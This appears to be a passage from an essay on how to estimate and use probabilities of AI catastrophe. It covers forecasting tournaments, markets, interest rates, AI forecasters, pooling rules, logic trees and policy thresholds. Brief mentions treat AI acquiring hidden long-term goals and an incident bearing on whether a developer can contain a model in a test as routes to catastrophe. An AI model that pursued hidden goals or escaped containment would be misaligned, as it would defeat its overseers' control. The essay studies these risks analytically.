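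The number of questions needed therefore falls from a trillion to about a thousand if both forecasters answer the same questions and all of the questions concern rare events. Larger errors take even fewer questions to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of a long series of independent events whose true probability is one in a million, then by the rule of three, 300 questions without an event are enough to reject the 1%. Confirming the one in a million would take about three million questions.

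A tournament of rare-event questions would be demanding but possible to run. Its organisers would have to find a thousand largely independent events with probabilities below 1%, of which only about five would happen on average. Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection is that skill at one kind of question may not extend to a very different kind. If an excellent election forecaster announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it. The tournament wouldn't answer this objection, because its questions would be about events such as dam failures and coups, not AI catastrophe.

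They also suspect that the logarithmic score inflates estimates. The penalty for saying zero and being wrong is infinite, while the penalty for saying 1% about something that never happens is tiny, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has reason to choose a number near the top. They explain in a footnote that the best answer is the mean of the range, while what people intuitively believe may be closer to the median. If someone finds risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 3% equally plausible, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 1%. The mean is that person's probability of catastrophe, as it was for Bates's simulated worlds, so in this respect the logarithmic score rewards the right answer.

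### Scoring people against one another

For questions about 2100, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. In some tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

The method assumes that forecasters can get closer to the truth by working harder, and that they have no better way to predict each other's answers than to look for the truth themselves. If both assumptions hold, everyone researches carefully and expects the others to reach similar answers. The Covid-19 questions suited the method because a diligent forecaster could look up infection rates and the results of earlier measures.

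For AI catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions. Forecasters can uncover little evidence by working hard, and they now have an easy shortcut because the medians from the 2022 tournament are public. Suppose every member of a new panel privately puts the risk at 0.2% but expects the others to answer 3%, the figure from last time. Each member scores best by answering 3%, so the organisers would see close agreement on a number that no one on the panel believes. A shared bias has the same effect even without a shortcut. If the whole panel overestimates the risk fivefold, a member who notices and corrects the error will score worse than the rest.

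### Contracts and interest rates

A prediction market rewards accuracy with money. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 10 cents, traders are behaving roughly as if the event had a 10% chance. But nobody can collect on a contract that pays out when humanity goes extinct, so a self-interested buyer who plans to hold it to the end should pay nothing for it, however high the risk. Someone might still buy it hoping to resell it at a higher price. The price then reflects what traders expect other traders to think, a weakness it shares with reciprocal scoring.

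Contracts on smaller disasters can pay out, and a market on whether AI causes a hundred deaths by 2030 would work much like one on an election. Over longer horizons, prices are hard to interpret as probabilities. A trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay only about 3 cents today for a contract with a 10% chance of paying $1 in 2050. The price of a contract on a small disaster would also be weak evidence about the probability of a large one, which may have different causes.

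Some economists have looked instead at a market that already exists and is enormous. In an online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected powerful AI soon would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If people save less, borrowers must offer more. In the simplest standard model,

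*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ,

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ is the annual probability of extinction. The paper that grew out of the post, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, presented as a way to forecast AI, uses growth above 30% a year as its optimistic case and extinction as its pessimistic one. Both raise *r*, so a high rate can't show which one investors expect.

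Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when they wrote the post, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or investors were badly mistaken. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

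Rates are no longer low. Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that by August 2026, inflation-adjusted borrowing costs across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds had passed 3%, close to its highest since 2008, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026). The nominal ten-year yield reached 5.34% at the start of October, its highest since 2002.

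The rise in long-term yields has ordinary explanations that don't involve fear of extinction, although it looks like the signal the three economists told people to watch for. Governments are running large deficits, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice their total for all of 2025. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly through expectations of growth (The News International, *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank also thinks investors may be anticipating a productivity boom (Yasmin, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, 2026).

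Bond yields after AI news point the other way. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US bond yields around 30 major model releases by leading laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simple model, each release would have lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to a fall of almost 3 points in the annual probability, which is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi turn to other explanations.

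AI could instead make shareholders richer while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income and save more. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which this pushes the safe interest rate close to zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. If this is possible, neither high nor low rates are strong evidence of what investors expect from AI.

Even if the simple model were exactly right, interest rates could not settle most of the dispute. A probability *p* of extinction within thirty years adds −ln(1 − *p*)/30 to the annual yield on a thirty-year bond. That is 0.03 percentage points for a 1% risk, 0.35 for 10% and 7.7 for 90%. A total real yield of a little over 3% is thus strong evidence that investors as a group don't share MIRI's 90% estimate, though they may be wrong. But if investors raised their estimate from 1% to 10%, the yield would rise by only about a third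 of a percentage point, which a change in government borrowing could easily hide.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

AI systems can now produce forecasts. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects forecasts from four leading models. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The exercise runs weekly, according to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts.

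| Median forecast, 10 September 2026 | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Harford's "under 5%" for 2050 may come from a different week. The institute's figures imply an annual risk from AI of about 0.3% between 2030 and 2050, and half that afterwards. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, the other two forecasts must both be between 4.5% and 7.5%, so Opus 5's is well below the rest.

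The main argument for taking the forecasts seriously is the models' record. In July 2026 an AI system reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. Parity here means that the difference was not statistically significant (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. In a separate contest run by Metaculus in the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 a year earlier (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot.

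Models can also answer hundreds of questions every week, so the institute can ask about many dates and levels of harm. A change in the median from one week to the next could be a useful signal, but it could also result only from replacing one of the four models with a newer one.

Agreement among language models about the risk of AI catastrophe is poor evidence that their estimates are right. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models, without web access, the AI Impacts survey question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of AI researchers surveyed. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones, and giving a model more time to reason barely changed its estimate. The models referred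 to surveys, forecasters or other expert opinion in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo training data, including published polls, and reflect how developers aligned the models.

If 241 models have learned from much the same texts, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than the opinion of a few. The same applies to four models from two companies, which can also look up human panels' published forecasts. They don't simply copy those forecasts, though, since AIRO's 6% for 2050 is three times the median that human experts gave in the early summer.

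About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute tested AI models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the models are still behind the best superforecasters. The weakness on conditional questions matters because AIRO publishes conditional forecasts. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own expectations, their estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

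A policymaker would also want to know whether slowing AI down would reduce the risk, which is even harder to forecast. Alexander describes a plan at the institute to test causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Researchers can't do this in the real world, but they could at least use the game to test whether models distinguish causes from coincidences.

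Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, as with the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem. If AIRO's models still do this, their estimates of the risk are probably somewhat too low, for the same reasons as the superforecasters' estimates.

None of the models' successes involved events as rare as those AIRO covers. A model could reach parity on ForecastBench and still be consistently wrong by a factor of ten on probabilities below 1%. Detecting such an error would take something like the thousand rare-event questions in the earlier calculation. AIRO's own forecasts won't provide this test soon, because having no catastrophe by the end of 2030 would be only 1.05 times as probable under its 0.47% forecast as under a forecast of 5%.

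## Combining estimates that assume different mechanisms, and deciding with the result

A minister who asks how likely an AI catastrophe is could find estimates of 5% in Carlsmith's original report, 0.12% from sceptical forecasters, 20% from the people who debated them, and 12.3% from a panel of four language models. These estimates are for different events and dates, and they assume different mechanisms. The minister might ask which method is best before combining any of them.

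### Grading the methods

Beard and colleagues tried to answer that for existential hazards in general. They reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and graded ten methods on four criteria. These were rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it measures and handles doubt about the result), accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it) and utility (how much its results help policymakers).

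| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (fault trees that allow for dependence between parts) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
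| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that weight some experts more | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

All the sources on AI in their review relied at least partly on opinion, and simple surveys were the most common method. The reviewers recommended structured elicitation for AI in particular, and the teams led by Saeri and Murray have since used it. But the grades are informal, and a high grade for one hazard may not apply to another. Researchers can adapt climate models to study extreme warming because the physics is well understood, but nobody has a comparable model of AI development.

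Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that easier methods tend to give worse results, so better estimates will take more work. He also separated the probability of an event from the probability that it is severe enough to count. If a nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening and a 5% chance of ending civilisation if it does, the risk is 0.5%. He pointed out that many decisions don't need a probability. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off but thought the field could easily improve on both counts. Their original review had complained that researchers often skip easy steps, such as explaining their reasoning and stating their uncertainty.

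Other researchers had proposed showing a panel the results of every method and asking it for one overall judgement. Beard and colleagues worried that this would blend very different perspectives and lose what each contributed. Seismologists combine rival models in a way that keeps each one visible.

### Logic trees in earthquake science

To estimate the chance of strong shaking at a nuclear plant, seismologists need to know how often nearby faults rupture and how the ground carries the shaking. Experts disagree about both. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), two major studies of American plants in the 1980s produced clearly different results, and experts within each study also disagreed. The Commission and two other sponsors then had a committee design a structured process for using expert judgement. The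 process aims to represent the whole range of technically defensible interpretations, so the experts don't have to agree.

The usual tool is a logic tree. Each point of disagreement is a node, each rival model is a branch, and the weights of the branches at a node add to one. OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for a program that calculates earthquake hazard, gives an example with three possible angles for a fault and two models of ground motion, which makes six paths through the tree. Suppose a tree has only two paths, one implying a 2% chance of strong shaking within fifty years and the other 10%. With weights of 70% and 30%, the average is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%. This is the same formula used for the totals of analysts A and B.

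Choosing the weights requires judgement. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), which applies the method to power grids, gives 60% to a model that represents the physics directly and 40% to a simpler one kept as an independent check. Readers can see these weights and try others. *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2026) proposes adjusting the weights by a measure of how trustworthy each model is, and checking each model for bias at a series of increasing magnitudes.

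Seismologists still argue about what the average means. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, illustrate the disagreement with an example of two boys who own biased coins. One boy has two coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time, and the other has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if one unknown boy tosses the same unknown coin every time, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%.

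Rival scientific models are like the second case, because the Earth follows the same physics throughout. Marzocchi and colleagues therefore prefer to report the whole spread of results. AI risk is also like the second case, since takeover either is a real danger or isn't, and an average of 10% may match nobody's account. The average is still useful for a single choice. A person who must bet on the next toss without knowing which coin it is should treat heads as 54% likely.

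### A logic tree for AI

Several mechanisms of AI catastrophe can be real at once, so they can't each be a branch of a probability tree. Four mechanisms that may each be real or not would need 16 branches, one for each combination. A simpler tree would use rival accounts of how AI develops as its branches and count every mechanism within each account. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

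| Account of AI development | Weight | Chance of catastrophe if it is right | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads slowly, as a normal technology | 45% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| AI becomes extremely capable, and developers can shape its goals | 30% | 3% | 0.9% |
| AI becomes extremely capable and acquires hidden long-term goals | 15% | 40% | 6.0% |
| Something nobody has described | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
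| Total | 100% | | 7.6% |

The second row includes misuse and gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI system did what its developers wanted. The third row supplies most of the total. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the third row to the first cuts the total from 7.6% to 3.7%, so the third row's weight is the first thing to check for anyone who disputes the total.

Getting defensible weights would be much harder than drawing the tree. An established method developed by Roger Cooke gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Beard and colleagues think it is poorly suited to existential risk, because nobody knows how skill at short-term questions relates to skill at questions about existential risk. Another approach gives more weight to experts whose answers stay the same when they are asked again. Two researchers did this with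 forecasts of sea-level rise made two years apart, but an expert may change an answer because the evidence has changed. The earthquake process at least separates the experts who argue for a model from the team that sets the weights. In a version for AI, Yudkowsky and Narayanan could each argue for an account without setting its weight.

The last row of the table is easy to leave out, and Japan's experience shows the danger. The earthquake of March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0 and, with the tsunami it caused, left about 20,000 people dead or missing. According to Fujiwara, Morikawa and Okumura's *Revision of seismic hazard assessment after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake*, the national hazard maps did not account for an earthquake of that kind. The mapmakers had assumed a maximum in the low 8s, and each step up in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck* points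 out that the 2004 Sumatra earthquake had already discredited the model behind that assumption. Ancient tsunami deposits also recorded three large earthquakes in the region in the past 3,000 years, so some scientists could have described the missing branch. *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard* covers the debate over whether such failures discredit the method itself.

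For AI, we have no evidence comparable to tsunami deposits for deciding how much weight to give the unknown branch. In the invented tree, raising the chance of catastrophe in that branch from 5% to 40% increases the total from 7.6% to 11.1%. This matters less than overlooked accidents did in the nuclear example, because the listed dangers are already large.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

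A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the soundness of the argument behind the estimate, so that

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety report supplies only P(*X* | *A*). Suppose it says one in a million, and a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious error. If the argument is wrong, the reader would put the catastrophe at 1%. The total is then

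0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Even if the reader puts the catastrophe at only 0.1% when the argument is wrong, the risk is still about eleven times the reported figure.

It is reasonable to assume a 1% chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists didn't yet know about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7,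 so the test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Their examples include a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One analysis put the risk that its collisions would create planet-destroying "strange matter" below two in a billion a year. The argument needed about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers found a gap in the safety argument, though their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

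Relying on several independent arguments reduces the risk of error. The paper's main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, where a study of the risk from black holes gave three arguments, each meant to apply if the previous one failed. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. Ord and colleagues still thought the collider needed further safety analysis.

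For AI, the formula changes extremely low estimates by the largest factor. Thorstad's figures for Carlsmith's premises give a probability of 0.00002%. Someone who thinks Thorstad's reasoning has a 5% chance of being wrong, and would put catastrophe at 5% in that case, gets 0.25%, which is more than 12,000 times as high. The formula lowers very high estimates. A reader who would put extinction at 90% if MIRI's argument is sound and 5% if it isn't, and who gives the argument a 70% chance of being sound, ends up at about 65%. An estimate of 10% with a 1% chance of error hardly changes.

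The formula doesn't settle the dispute, because it also requires an estimate of P(*X* | not *A*). Physicists can agree that a collider would probably be harmless even if one safety argument failed, but people who disagree about AI have no agreed estimate for the case where an argument fails.

### Averaging 20% and 0.12%

Suppose the minister consults only the two groups from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose final medians for extinction or a near-total collapse by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. The arithmetic mean is 10%. Another common rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25 and 0.12% is odds of 0.0012, so the combined odds are

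√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173,

which is a probability of 1.7%. (Forecasters use odds because the geometric means of the probabilities themselves would be 1.5% for catastrophe and 89% for its absence, which don't add up to 100%.) The answer changes by a factor of six although neither group has changed its mind.

The arithmetic mean is defensible if one of the two groups' rival accounts is right and the minister thinks each is equally likely to be, which makes it a logic tree with two equally weighted branches. The geometric mean of odds is better suited to forecasters who share an account and are estimating the same quantity, each off by some factor. If three engineers use the same fault tree and put a pump failure at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, their errors may well cancel out at around 1 in 1,000, which is the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean would be about 1 in 270, mostly because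 of the highest estimate.

The geometric rule also gives the same answer whether people update before or after pooling. Suppose both groups see an event that they agree is ten times likelier if a catastrophe is coming. Multiplying the pooled odds by ten gives 15%, and so does pooling the two updated estimates. With the arithmetic mean, updating the average gives 53%, while averaging the updated estimates gives 36%. These differ because the second calculation leaves the weights at 50% each. The concerned group gave the event a higher probability, so its weight should rise to about 73%, which brings the average to 53% as well.

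Both rules can give a few people great influence, as the overall estimates from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers show.

| Reviewers included | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 17% | 1.3% |
| Without the two lowest | 20% | 7% |
| Without the two highest | 6% | 0.4% |

(The calculation treats "over 77%" as 77% and "under 0.001%" as 0.001%.) The arithmetic mean barely changes if a sceptic says one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, but the geometric mean is so sensitive to low estimates that a single zero would make it zero. The choice of mean also affects forecasts of other disasters. In a reply on nuclear war published in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a forecaster accepted that using a geometric mean for one input would lower his estimate somewhat.

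For AI, the arithmetic mean is better justified, because the two groups disagree mainly about how the world works. But its 10% depends on giving the groups equal weight, and the evidence doesn't establish that they should have it. If the weight could be anything from zero to one, the estimate should be reported as an interval from 0.12% to 20%. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) warns that readers may mistake a precise probability for an accurate one when the uncertainty comes mostly from incomplete knowledge.

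Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, note that policymakers and journalists often reduce a probability range to its middle or one of its ends. Others see a wide range and conclude that experts know too little for the risk to matter. One study gave a 90% interval from 0.001% to 7% for the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Rowe and Beard think an upper end that high is a reason to give the risk more attention. They add that groups with different estimates can sometimes cooperate if they agree on an upper or lower bound.

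### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor would tell the minister not to base restrictions on any of these figures, however carefully someone pools them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly would hurt the companies and individuals who benefit from open models. The government owes them a justification, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% does not provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts as academic work, or to private companies using them.

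They know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

**Inductive estimates** rely on past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to estimate this way, and AI catastrophe is much harder still. Critics argue that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

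**Deductive estimates** follow from a trusted model. In one Sherlock Holmes story, the detective can put his chance of catching a thief at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the thief is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. Astronomers can similarly use physics and crater counts to estimate the chance of an impact. For AI, the nearest attempts estimate how much computing power would match a human brain, but their assumptions are much less well supported and they don't address loss of control.

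Only **subjective estimates** remain, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer. A good forecasting record can't replace the missing justification, partly because a forecaster can have a good record and still make large errors about rare events.

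They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause in the AI safety community. They accept that other biases could push estimates down, but they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Errors matter because even a 1% chance of billions of deaths could seem to justify halting AI development. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published the following year, they still rejected probabilities of catastrophe as a basis for policy.

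Their criticism of inductive and deductive estimates is mostly right. People haven't agreed on a reference class for AI catastrophe, and Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates that differed by a factor of millions even though they used the same six premises. But "nothing" is too strong, because the Hugging Face intrusion was good evidence about whether a leading developer can contain a model in a test, which matters for several routes to catastrophe.

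### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The essay says that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader who commented on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate that risk, nobody can be confident about how a restriction would affect it. The reader also thought that policies should work well whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible. Appealing to the burden of proof doesn't answer the objection. A government can use the burden of proof to decide what to do when the evidence is insufficient, but not to show that restrictions make catastrophe more likely.

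*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is also a choice. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but they could point to a particular part, a rubber seal that stiffened in the cold, and NASA could have waited for warmer weather. Restricting AI, by contrast, would be a far greater sacrifice than a short launch delay, and advocates of a restriction disagree with their critics about the mechanism.

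Defenders of forecasting also say that refusing to name a probability leaves an implicit one in place, because a government that turns down a safety measure acts as if the risk were too low to justify the cost. This describes the government's behaviour correctly, but it might also refuse because it thinks the measure would fail or would violate people's rights. The implicit probability can be worked out only if the measure's cost and effect are known.

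Another commenter doubted that anyone can define the risk that a policy is meant to reduce. Astronomers can calculate how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to stop it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of building a useful product. The commenter concluded that probabilities are useless here. That goes too far, because a minister can compare the risk under a proposed law with the risk under existing laws, as Saeri's team tried to do by asking experts to assume business as usual. But the comparison requires estimating the law's effect, which is at least as hard as estimating the risk.

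### Two decisions and their thresholds

Many decisions depend only on whether the probability is above or below some threshold. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe, *C* the cost of a policy, and *r* the fraction of the risk that the policy removes. If the only benefit is avoiding the catastrophe, the policy is worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*rL*).

Hinton's remark that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing is a threshold argument, because most people would refuse at 1% too. But a passenger can usually take another bus, while a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up its benefits and may not stop anyone else from building it.

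Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and value each life at $1 million, far below the figures that American agencies use. *L* is then $8,000 trillion, leaving out future generations. Suppose also that there are two policies, both invented for this example. The first is an incident office that would make AI developers report near misses and would investigate them. It would cost $10 billion over a decade and remove a hundredth of the risk. The second is a set of strict limits that a group of countries would place on training new models. The limits would cost $20 trillion in lost output and remove only a twentieth of the risk, because developers elsewhere would carry on.

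| Probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit of the incident office (cost $10 billion) | Expected benefit of the limits (cost $20 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, the concerned group's median | $16 trillion | $80 trillion |
| 10%, the arithmetic mean | $8 trillion | $40 trillion |
| 1.7%, the geometric mean of odds | $1.4 trillion | $7 trillion |
| 0.12%, the sceptical group's median | $96 billion | $0.5 trillion |

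The incident office is worth its cost in every row. Thorstad's estimate would reduce the expected benefit from preventing catastrophe to $16 million, far too little to justify the cost, but the office would also prevent ordinary harm. If cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, the office would pay for itself by preventing 0.2% of it, even with no risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor could support it on their own principles. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, compares such choices to switching off the light when leaving a room, which is clearly sensible without a risk analysis because it saves money and slightly reduces global warming.

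The limits on training have a threshold of 5%, which falls between the two pooled estimates, so a minister would adopt them if using the arithmetic mean but not the geometric mean. Baum lists restricting advanced AI among the decisions that call for a quantitative analysis, because it would sacrifice large benefits, possibly including protection from other catastrophes.

Such a decision depends on the effect of the limits as well as on *p*. If the limits removed half of the risk instead of a twentieth, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, and only the sceptical group's estimate would be below it. If they increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they would be a mistake at any probability, and a worse one the higher *p* is. Research into what a restriction would do may therefore be more useful to the minister than another survey on the probability of catastrophe. Further work on that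 probability is worth funding only if it could move the estimate across the threshold.

### Taking the probability as given

Some analysts work out what follows from each possible value of the probability instead of estimating it. Bostrom does this in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, assuming that a successful superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives.

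A small calculation shows how such reasoning works. Suppose people alive today have 40 more years on average, and would have 400 if superintelligence went well. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. Building it raises their expected years of life whenever

400 × (1 − *p*) > 40,

which holds for any *p* below 90%. By this standard, Hinton and the superforecasters would make the same choice despite their different estimates.

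But the choice is rarely between building superintelligence now and never building it. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay costs those people their chance of a longer life. It is worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk by enough in the meantime. Ignoring the ordinary years of life, which are few by comparison, the break-even condition is

(1 − *p*₁) × 0.9925 = 1 − *p*₀,

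where *p*₀ is the risk now and *p*₁ the risk a year later. If the risk is 20%, it must fall by at least 0.6 percentage points to justify the delay. If it is 1%, it must fall by three quarters, to about 0.25%. At 0.12%, even eliminating the risk would not be enough.

These results count only people who are already alive. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent would accept a year's delay for a far smaller reduction in risk, because the harm from the delay is very small compared with the loss of those generations. Two ministers could therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe and the forecast for safety research, and still disagree about whether to wait.
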